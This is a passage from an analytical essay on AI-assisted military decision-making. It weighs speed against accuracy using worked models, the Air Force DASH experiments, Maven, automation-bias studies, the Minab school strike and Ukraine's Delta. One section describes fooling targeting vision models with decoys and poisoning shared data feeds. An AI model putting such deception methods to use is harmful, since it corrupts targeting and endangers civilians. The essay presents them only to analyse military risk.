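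Because each stage waits for the one before, the Navy can use the cycle to find where it loses time. In an invented example, the destroyer needs nine days to get its data ashore, the secrecy review takes twelve, the engineers take two, and testing takes seven. Engineers who worked ten times faster would save less than two days out of thirty. Stuart Wagner, then the Navy's data chief, described real delays of this kind in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall, seeking rapid adaptation* (2025). Ships' communications are often so poor that flying a hard drive home is faster than transmitting the data, and combat aircraft record over the last flight's data before anyone downloads it. Approving new software for military networks can take months, while in Ukraine each side often counters the other's latest trick within 24 hours. Wagner expected the Navy to sign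 its strategy in about a month, but it took eleven.

Small gains can add up quickly if they compound. Suppose every cycle makes a force's drones 1 percent more effective. After 90 days, a force that completes a cycle every day would have drones about 2.4 times as effective, while the drones of a force that takes a week per cycle would be only about 13 percent more effective. This is the arithmetic behind the Navy's claim that over a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy."

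A force on a weekly cycle that gained 7 percent each time would end up about 2.3 times as effective, almost level with the daily one, so the quality of each lesson matters as much as the pace. The claim also assumes that the gains last. If the enemy cancels each improvement within a day, as Wagner's account of Ukraine suggests, a fast learner only keeps level with a fast opponent and has an advantage only against a slow one.

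The Navy has nonetheless decided in advance to favour speed over care. It wants a "wartime footing" in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reported that Navy Secretary Hung Cao ordered the creation of an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. The council's tasks include authorising, before any war starts, wartime changes to the rules for sharing and classifying data and for deploying AI. Whether delay is the greater risk depends on what the Navy gains and loses by deciding faster.

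### What a saved minute is worth

Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and, while it is there, is equally likely to leave in any given minute. The chance that it is still there *t* minutes after a drone first spots it is then e^(−*t*/30), where e is about 2.718. With the 60-minute cycle from the previous section, only 14 percent of launchers are still there when the strike arrives. If software does the machine-assisted work ten times faster, the cycle takes 19.5 minutes and 52 percent are still there. If the human review is also cut from 15 minutes to 10.5, the cycle takes 15 minutes and 61 percent are still there.

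The object also has to be a launcher. Suppose reviewers with the full 15 minutes are right about 95 of every 100 objects they approve, and reviewers with 10.5 minutes are right about 80. The share of approvals that end in a hit on a real launcher is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance that the launcher is still there:

- full review: 0.95 × 0.52 ≈ 0.50
- shorter review: 0.80 × 0.61 ≈ 0.49

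The shorter review does not increase the number of launchers destroyed, and it raises the number of wrong objects from 5 to 20 in every 100 approvals. If those objects are buildings, the force makes four times as many mistaken strikes. If they are vehicles that come and go like launchers, it makes nearly five times as many, because the faster strikes also hit more of them before they leave.

The answer changes with how long targets stay. The table gives the number of real targets hit per 100 approvals.

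| Average stay | 60-minute cycle, 95% correct | 19.5-minute cycle, 95% correct | 15-minute cycle, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 50 | 49 |
| 1 day | 91 | 94 | 79 |
| *Wrong objects approved* | *5* | *5* | *20* |

The advocates are right about the first step, removing the copying and waiting. Against targets that stay for half an hour, it raises hits from 13 to 50 with no loss of accuracy. The case for the second step, cutting the review, is weaker. Against targets that stay for a day, it loses 15 hits and adds 15 mistakes. Against targets that stay for five minutes, it doubles the hits from two to four, but adds roughly seven mistaken approvals for each extra launcher hit. A commander might accept that many mistakes to stop a launcher about to fire on a city, but hardly to destroy an empty supply truck.

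The model also gives a rule for when to stop checking. Each minute of delay reduces the number of remaining launchers by about a thirtieth, so another minute of review is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct identification by more than a thirtieth of its current value. If that chance is 80 percent, the extra minute must add more than about 2.7 percentage points. The rule counts only hits, so a force that also wants to avoid hitting the wrong target would need to check for longer.

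The fall from 95 to 80 percent is an assumption. If accuracy fell only to 90 percent, the shorter review would raise hits to about 55 in 100, and it would still raise them at any accuracy above about 82 percent. Only experiments and field records can show how much accuracy a hurried reviewer loses. Launcher crews also follow drills instead of leaving at random. If every crew left after exactly ten minutes, a 15-minute cycle would hit no more of them than a 19.5-minute one. If a drone can follow the launcher when it drives away, leaving no longer saves the crew, so keeping a drone overhead may achieve more than hurrying the officer's review.

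### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The best-known objection to the case for speed concerns what the reviewers do in those 15 minutes. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats military AI as an economic problem. It divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgment about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction. When one ingredient gets cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they must combine with it becomes more valuable. Digital cameras, for example, made photographs almost free, and the work shifted to choosing among them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that in war the scarce ingredients are good data and clear judgment.

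Suppose the software reports a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 10 percent chance that it is a bus. One officer thinks that hitting a bus is five times as bad as hitting a launcher is good. The expected value of a strike is 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so this officer fires. A second officer, given the same prediction, thinks it is twenty times as bad, gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and holds fire. If the software reported a 96 percent chance of a launcher, the second officer would fire too, but no improvement in the software can determine which officer is right about how bad it is to hit a bus.

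Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty, organisational friction and "chronic controversy", rather than the rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power that are usually forecast. People will argue over the data and judgments that the machines depend on. Armed forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex and need more people to prepare data and set goals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, four years later, fits the forecast well. The two sides disagreed about which uses were acceptable, and a more accurate model could not have settled that.

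Defenders of faster decisions reply that machines will leave people more time for judgment. Price quotes a Northern Command officer who said in 2021 that AI tools give the human "more time and more options". People get more time for judgment only if commanders spend the time saved on review, and commanders are tempted to shorten that review when a target may soon disappear.

Commanders can also exercise judgment in advance by writing rules. A rule might allow fire on any launcher that has just fired and stands more than 500 metres from a building. In an empty desert, this rule works and removes the need for a review. It fails when the crew parks beside a column of refugees, because its writers didn't think to include tents or people on foot. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, favours designs that let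 people exercise authority at machine speed, but also notes that AI can give political leaders fewer opportunities to intervene. Rules written in advance suit situations that people can foresee, which tend to be simpler.

### Is war like a game of chess?

Advocates of speed like to compare war to chess. Price quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of Northern Command, saying that the new network would help decision-makers think "two or three moves downstream". *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, uses a stronger version of the comparison, in which one player makes three moves while the other makes one.

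A chess player who got three moves for each of the opponent's would win almost every time. But in chess both players can see the whole board, the pieces always move the same way, and the rules fix what counts as winning. In war an enemy can hide forces, invent new weapons, or decide that losing a city is acceptable. A side that quickly attacks the wrong place may end up worse off than if it had not acted.

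In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), the international relations scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen press this objection further. They argue that command depends on abduction, or working out the best explanation for a particular set of facts, while machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from many past cases. If bridging equipment vanishes from an enemy depot, and it came back within a week on nine of the last ten occasions, induction suggests another exercise. An officer who also knows that soldiers have lost their leave and hospitals have stocked up on blood may conclude that an attack is coming, although no past case looked like this one. Hunter and Bowen insist that more data or computing power can't close the gap between the two kinds of reasoning.

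They point out that even in closed games, a strong AI can have weaknesses that people can exploit. Years after computers had overtaken the best human Go players, a person found a way to beat a strong Go program. They also cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about a 2020 trial in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. The AI had become so used to complicated threats that a simpler one fooled it.

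Hunter and Bowen's argument about logic is weaker now. Current language models can propose several explanations for an unfamiliar set of facts and compare them, which is roughly what Hunter and Bowen thought machine learning couldn't do. The difference between war and a game still matters for a different reason, because war gives a model much less feedback. A Go program plays millions of games and learns the result of each. No one can replay an invasion, so no one knows how often a model's explanation of a single strange event is right, especially when the enemy is trying to mislead it.

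This weakens the case for speed more for some tasks than for others. Scheduling tankers and intercepting a missile whose flight obeys known physics both resemble closed games. Paparo makes a similar distinction in GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, where he says, "The more defensive you are, the more you should rely on machines". Speed helps much less in guessing why an enemy general has moved a division, which is nothing like a closed game.

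### Orientation before speed

The guess about the enemy general belongs to the step that Boyd valued most. Price argues that the Pentagon's network programme assumes forces must act faster and with fuller information, and that Boyd challenged this assumption. Speed alone doesn't produce the confusion Boyd wanted, because an opponent may correctly expect each fast move.

Suppose a commander is convinced that the enemy will cross a river in the north. Good software lets the staff complete a decision cycle every four minutes, and in each cycle they send another company north to meet the boats and smoke on the bank. The enemy crosses in the south. After ten cycles, ten companies have moved the wrong way, even though every sensor report may have been accurate. A slower commander who suspected a feint would have had to move only once.

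Speed can also help a commander correct such a mistake, since someone who checks every four minutes has more chances to notice that the boats in the north never set out. But this helps only if the staff uses each result to test its assumptions. Definitions have moved toward including this. Paparo's includes "assess, learn and adjust", which are not among the four steps of OODA.

Mean Time to Effect measures how long the Navy takes to respond, but not whether the response was right. An office could improve its score by rushing out trivial updates or by testing less. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that he also compares projects by speed, cost and effectiveness, which would expose some of these shortcuts. In the same interview he asked whether the Navy could shrink the loop to "infinitesimally small numbers", which would leave almost no time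 for orientation.

A force can also be quick and well informed in every engagement and still lose the war. Price observes that perfectly executed operations may fail under a flawed strategy, and gives Afghanistan as the likely example. American forces there usually found targets, made decisions and struck faster than the Taliban, which helped them win firefights but couldn't make up for a strategy that didn't work.

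### Turning a fast system against its owner

An enemy can make up for being slower by corrupting the faster side's information. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect data and judgment to become attractive targets. The subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgment as both an organisational strength and "a strategic liability".

Jamming does the most damage when nobody notices it. Suppose a jammed link delays a drone's reports by 40 minutes, but the map still shows the launcher as if it had just been sighted. A headquarters with a 15-minute cycle then strikes 55 minutes after the real sighting, and in the model above the chance that the launcher is still there drops from 61 percent to 16 percent. The delay wipes out the whole gain from the faster cycle, although the headquarters still measures its cycle as 15 minutes. Displaying the age of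 each report would help, provided officers under pressure look at it.

An enemy who learns which features the vision model uses to identify launchers can fool it with plywood copies that have those features, or hide a real launcher under something the model never flags. Corrupted data can do wider harm. Reconciling separate lists by hand wasted hours, but it sometimes exposed an error. With a single shared list, a false entry reaches everyone at once, and nobody has a second version to compare it with.

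Deciding faster multiplies the damage from corrupted data. If an enemy corrupts a data feed and the staff takes 30 minutes to notice, a headquarters that makes ten decisions an hour will have made five on bad information. One that makes a thousand an hour, the rate Army leaders have mentioned, will have made 500.

An American team lost an October 2020 wargame because the Pentagon's new concept for fighting a major war took good information for granted, according to a 2021 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the concept had assumed the kind of information dominance that American forces had in 1991.

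Lyons and colleagues accept most of this. They expect China to use jamming, cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and deception, and they tell the Pentagon not to count on complete information dominance. Their remedies are many cheap sensors, networks that reroute data around a broken link, and front-line units that know the commander's intent well enough to fight on when cut off. They also hope AI will help expose deception by flagging feints. This hope has some basis, because a decoy that must fool radar, infrared cameras and radio receivers together is harder to build than one that must fool a single camera. Slow staffs fall for tricks too, so the danger of attack is a reason to pay for backups and separate checks rather than to decide slowly. But backups and checks take time and money, and a force that drops them to go faster has less protection against attack.

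American commanders plan to do the same to their opponents. According to The Washington Times (2026), Paparo wants more systems for attacking enemy command and control so that his forces can keep decision superiority. China's army has its own doctrine for such attacks. If both sides damage each other's systems, experience working with little information may matter more than faster software.

### When waiting pays

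In some wars, waiting helps even when no systems are damaged. One reason is that a force can learn more about its targets. Suppose an enemy puts out ten launchers and forty decoys that look the same from the air. A force that strikes at once needs 50 missiles to be sure of destroying the ten launchers. If launchers stay for 30 minutes on average, as before, a force that watches for an hour sees about 86 percent of them drive away while the decoys stay put. It can follow those eight or nine with drones and strike them with one missile each. Waiting fails if the launchers are about to fire or the force can't spare the drones.

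Another reason is that modern battlefields favour the defender. Lyons and colleagues describe them as largely "defensive dominant", because drones and sensors make it dangerous to gather forces for an attack. *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-2044*, a National Defense University paper, makes the same case and predicts that a war with China would be long. Where attackers lose more than defenders, the side that rushes to act first may suffer heavier losses. In 1812 Russia's generals gave up ground, and eventually Moscow, to a faster and better-led French army, but Napoleon lost most of his men to hunger, cold, disease and battle.

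The National Defense University paper nevertheless urges American forces to manoeuvre early, take ground that the enemy will need, and make the enemy attack them there. Under that plan, speed matters most at the start, and the army that moved fastest spends the rest of the war defending the ground it took. During that defence, how quickly it can replace its drones and shells matters more than how quickly its headquarters can approve a strike.

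The best reply to the argument for patience is that a fast force can wait and still act quickly, an option a slow force lacks. A headquarters able to strike in 15 minutes can watch decoys for an hour and still act when a launcher raises its missiles. The machinery does allow this, which is a good reason to remove delays that serve no purpose. But whether officers can really choose to wait depends on what their superiors reward. Under a metric such as Mean Time to Effect, an hour of deliberate watching counts as delay.

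## What have experiments and recent wars shown?

Most published evidence on AI in military decisions is about speed, which is easy to measure. Much less is about accuracy, and hardly any is about whether faster decisions changed the outcome of a campaign. Most of the figures come from armed forces that use the systems or companies that sell them, and both have reasons to publish good results.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

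In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks and tested software for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Programmers wrote the software, and the Air Force compared the results with what crews achieved on their own.

In the April experiment, crews had to decide which actions, such as a strike, a rescue or a resupply flight, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to whatever appeared on the screen. Four companies and a military programming team built software to help them. Henley reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) that American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new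 software.

In July, six companies and a military team worked on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the tests, gave his own figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

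The September experiment covered whole courses of action, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Seven teams again supplied software, and British crews joined the Americans and Canadians. Henley reported the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action |
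| Teams building software | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Time with software | One-seventh of the time without it | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people alone | Not published | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many (official account), or 10 against 3 (Claude) | Not published |
| Usable share, software | Errors on par with people's | On par with people; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
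| Usable share, people | See above | Not published | 48% |

In the April comparison, crews always used the software second, after a first scenario had given them practice. That practice could account for part of the gain in speed, though it would hardly make anyone seven times faster on its own.

The speed gains reported in July are inconsistent, though both are large. The times Claude gave, eight seconds for the software against 16 minutes, would make the software 120 times faster, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, spoke of a 16-fold gain, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two officers may have timed different things, such as one tool's response and a whole team's work, but neither explained the difference.

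The number of options is a less useful measure. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem, three times as long as a crew took to solve it by hand. The software therefore helps only if it ranks the options well. Collins reports that it ranked them, but Claude said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described a plan that paired a target with a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud.

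The September result, 97 percent against 48, attracted the most attention, but it compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds several reasons for caution, all from Ohlund himself. The organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and then had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. People forgot or misremembered what they had read, but "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund put it. The company with the best tool had also put the documents into a form its software could use.

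War brings many unfamiliar problems, so an advantage in handling them is useful. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the software would do against experienced planners on problems they know. Organisers also had to simulate the weather by hand, which matters because cloud had caused errors in July. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who came to like the tools, described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions".

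Ohlund told Breaking Defense that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for use. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one of them to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent. Richards and Arrington explain that a "viable" plan is one that could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. A viable plan can still fail against an enemy who reacts to it. The DASH results provide good evidence of speed on single steps and some evidence of accuracy, but they don't measure the effect on a campaign.

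### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven is that 20 people did targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. It comes from Probasco, who interviewed Maven's users and makers and wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps could "match the performance" of the 2003 targeting cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people. The older cell had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

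The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of people, since the 2,000 were staff who supported the older cell and the 20 were the cell itself. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and other people collected the satellite images, maintained the software and kept the data flowing. If 200 of these people were doing work that the 2003 count included, the ratio would fall from 100 to one to about nine to one, which would still be a large reduction in staff.

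Some of the gain would have come without AI, since satellites, digital maps and military networks improved greatly over those twenty years. A fairer test would give two cells the same targets in the same exercise and let only one use Maven.

Probasco gives no figures for the performance that the corps matched, such as targets per hour or the share that the cell identified correctly, though she reports that the corps' commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Later publications have made the claim sound firmer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel", and CSIS called the comparison the "most striking publicly available measure" of Maven's productivity. Both repeat the same estimate, so they add no evidence for it.

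Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's algorithms. So at the time of the famous comparison, the software saved labour but made more mistakes than the people who checked it. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the gap may have closed.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

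Commanders answer worries about such mistakes by saying that a person approves the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Human approval protects people on the ground only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong, and psychologists have studied how often they do.

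In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They also measured how much each person knew about AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little more knowledge trusted it too readily. This automation bias levelled off only among those who knew the most. People's responses also depended on how hard the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

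The result is a problem for armies that are introducing AI quickly, because short courses may leave officers knowing just enough to trust the software too much. The Army's planned eight-hour course for Maven operators could have this effect, though Horowitz and Kahn did not test it. Their participants were members of the public who faced no enemy and no consequences.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an older experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured the size of the bias. Students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to events and some without. Students with the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed 3 percent. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges showed that the instruction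 was wrong.

Like students, professionals can be misled. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

Reading X-ray images is closer to a targeting officer's job. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

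If software wrongly labeled ten vehicles as launchers, reviewers who performed like the inexperienced radiologists would correct two of the errors, and even those who performed like the experienced ones would correct only four or five. None of the participants in these studies were targeting officers, who have different training, may have stronger reasons to doubt the software, and may have far less time.

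### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

The largest test in war came when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, named Operation Epic Fury by the Pentagon. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

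The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. If 1,000 targets were ten times the old limit, that limit was about 100 a day. But if the pace was a little more than double that of 2003, American forces were already managing several hundred a day before Maven existed. The tenfold figure may describe how many targets a staff could process, while the 2003 comparison concerns the pace of operations. Either way, the tenfold figure does not measure the increase in strikes that AI produced.

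The pace also fell after the opening day. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, put it at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Planners can prepare the first day's targets in advance, so the later rate is a better guide to how quickly a force can keep finding and striking new ones. But that rate depends on aircraft, tankers and missiles as well as software.

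American officials confirm that AI had a large role. They said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets.

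This is good evidence that staff work became faster, although it comes from the system's users. It doesn't establish how many more targets American forces hit because of AI. Al-Monitor says only that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell its reporters how well the system had performed. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Kane and Chaudhry report a related claim that Maven can now handle 5,000 targets in a day, about five times the total for the opening day in Iran.

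The effect on the campaign is the hardest to judge, but the opening hours tested the main promise of decision overmatch. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Iran still attacked American bases in those first hours, in what an Army report called "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones, but one drone went undetected and killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March.

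Iran might have fired even more if the first strikes had come more slowly, but the strikes did not paralyze its forces. A launch crew that already has a target list and standing orders to fire can carry them out without a working headquarters, so attacking the enemy's decision cycle does little to stop that crew.

### The school in Minab

On the campaign's first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian officials have said at least 175.

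Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times how the school became a target. American databases listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, which it had once been. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the site from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, planners loaded the uncorrected entry into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

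The false information about the school was already in the database, and people had failed to correct it. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). Nobody has reported that an AI model mistook a picture of the school for a barracks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the conclusion in its title to its sources. Staffs made such errors long before Maven. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building.

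The inquiry's officials nevertheless put part of the blame on AI, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Both statements can be true. If the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound, they made the same mistake as the students who missed events that the computer didn't flag.

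After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some. This source is probably close to Palantir, and nobody has published how many errors the function finds or misses. But software is good at checking old records against newer images, and the function could make strikes safer if commanders give reviewers time to act on the warnings.

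Time and staff were short before the attack. The inquiry's officials said the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site. Such reviews were not required but had become routine in recent years, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the error. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each, while a team of ten could spend about 14 minutes on each.

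Lawfare argues that AI lets bad data do harm at unprecedented speed and scale. In Minab, the scale mattered because a slower campaign would have left more days for someone to correct the entry. But the same argument applies to any fast campaign, including one that a very large staff planned by hand.

The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon says the Minab strike remains under investigation. In late October 2026 it had still not published its findings, and AI's role was unresolved, EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final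 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Even a full account of Minab would describe only one error. To judge the campaign's accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many of its 13,000 strikes hit something other than the intended kind of target, and the Pentagon has not published that number.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, has produced figures on the number of targets and some disputed figures on accuracy. The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the system produced 100 in a day. The military announced in early November 2023 that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. In its 51-day war in Gaza in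 2014, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or roughly 110 a day.

The pace of strikes rose about fourfold, far less than the rise in target production that Kochavi described. Some of the increase probably came from the government's much wider war aims and its greater tolerance of civilian deaths rather than from software.

Lavender is software that recommends people as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An early check of a sample had found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the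 target was a man.

If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in just over 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking the target's sex would miss most errors, because a man the software had mistaken for a militant would pass.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. Abraham's sources had used the system but remained anonymous, and the military has an interest in denying their account. Neither side has published records that would let outsiders check the error rate. The officers' account fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people with little time or experience accepted most of a machine's errors.

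Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and destroyed much of Gaza, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, after two years of war. Israel's supply of targets had not brought the quick victory that the theory of overmatch would predict against a much weaker enemy.

### Delta under Russian jamming

Neither Hamas nor Iran could do much to disrupt the attacker's command network. Russia can disrupt its opponent's network, so Ukraine's experience is a better guide to a war between major powers. Ukraine's Delta began as a volunteer project and became the armed forces' main digital map. It combines drone video, satellite images and unit reports, and soldiers can open it on a laptop or tablet.

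Most of what outsiders know about Delta's speed comes from the people who make and use it. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that Avengers, an AI tool connected to Delta, spots up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone footage, far more than analysts could find by watching every video. The figure counts detections, so a truck filmed by several drones may be counted more than once. The ministry has not published how many detections were wrong or how many led to a strike.

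Russian jamming reduces the information that drones supply to Ukraine's Delta battlefield map and disrupts the communications needed to act on it. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. According to Military Times, analysts have described how disrupted communications forced junior Ukrainian leaders to make important decisions with incomplete information and little guidance.

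Jamming can also make the strike itself miss. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks, the Russians had adapted their jammers and the rate had fallen to 6 percent. A gun crew then needed about 17 shells per hit instead of one or two, so each hit would have taken longer than before even if Delta had cut the time to choose a target to zero.

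Ukraine has adapted too. As Lyons and colleagues argue, sharing information quickly between units has helped it defend itself against a larger army. But Western ammunition, cheap drones and Russian mistakes also helped, and no study has separated Delta's contribution from theirs. Russian forces were still slowly gaining ground in the east through 2025.

Both armies now control many of their drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers can't affect. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, and in early 2025 its pilots attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine had Delta and could watch the roads from the air, but it could not keep them open, and in March it withdrew from most of the region.

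## Are China and Russia pursuing the same advantage?

American officials often defend the push to decide faster by saying that rivals are doing the same, which is about half right for China. The Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster, and it has asked companies for thousands of AI tools, including software to advise commanders. But it plans to win mainly by breaking an opponent's command system rather than outpacing it, and it wants software to strengthen control from the top. Russia has learned in Ukraine to find and hit targets quickly, mostly through cheap drones and long practice, and there is little sign of AI in its headquarters.

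### Intelligentized warfare and the battlefield singularity

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divides its modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. In 2017, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up this last phase. The PLA expects it to lead to what it calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to sensing, command and weapons.

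Command decisions have been part of the idea from the start. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game in which computers had long lost to experts. Officers on China's joint staff took the match as proof that AI could help plan operations and advise commanders. Around the same time, early American steps towards a national AI strategy heightened fears in Beijing of falling behind, according to the Hoover Institution. The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, reported in 2017 that PLA officers had also closely studied the Third Offset, a Pentagon technology drive that Robert Work led before he set up Project Maven.

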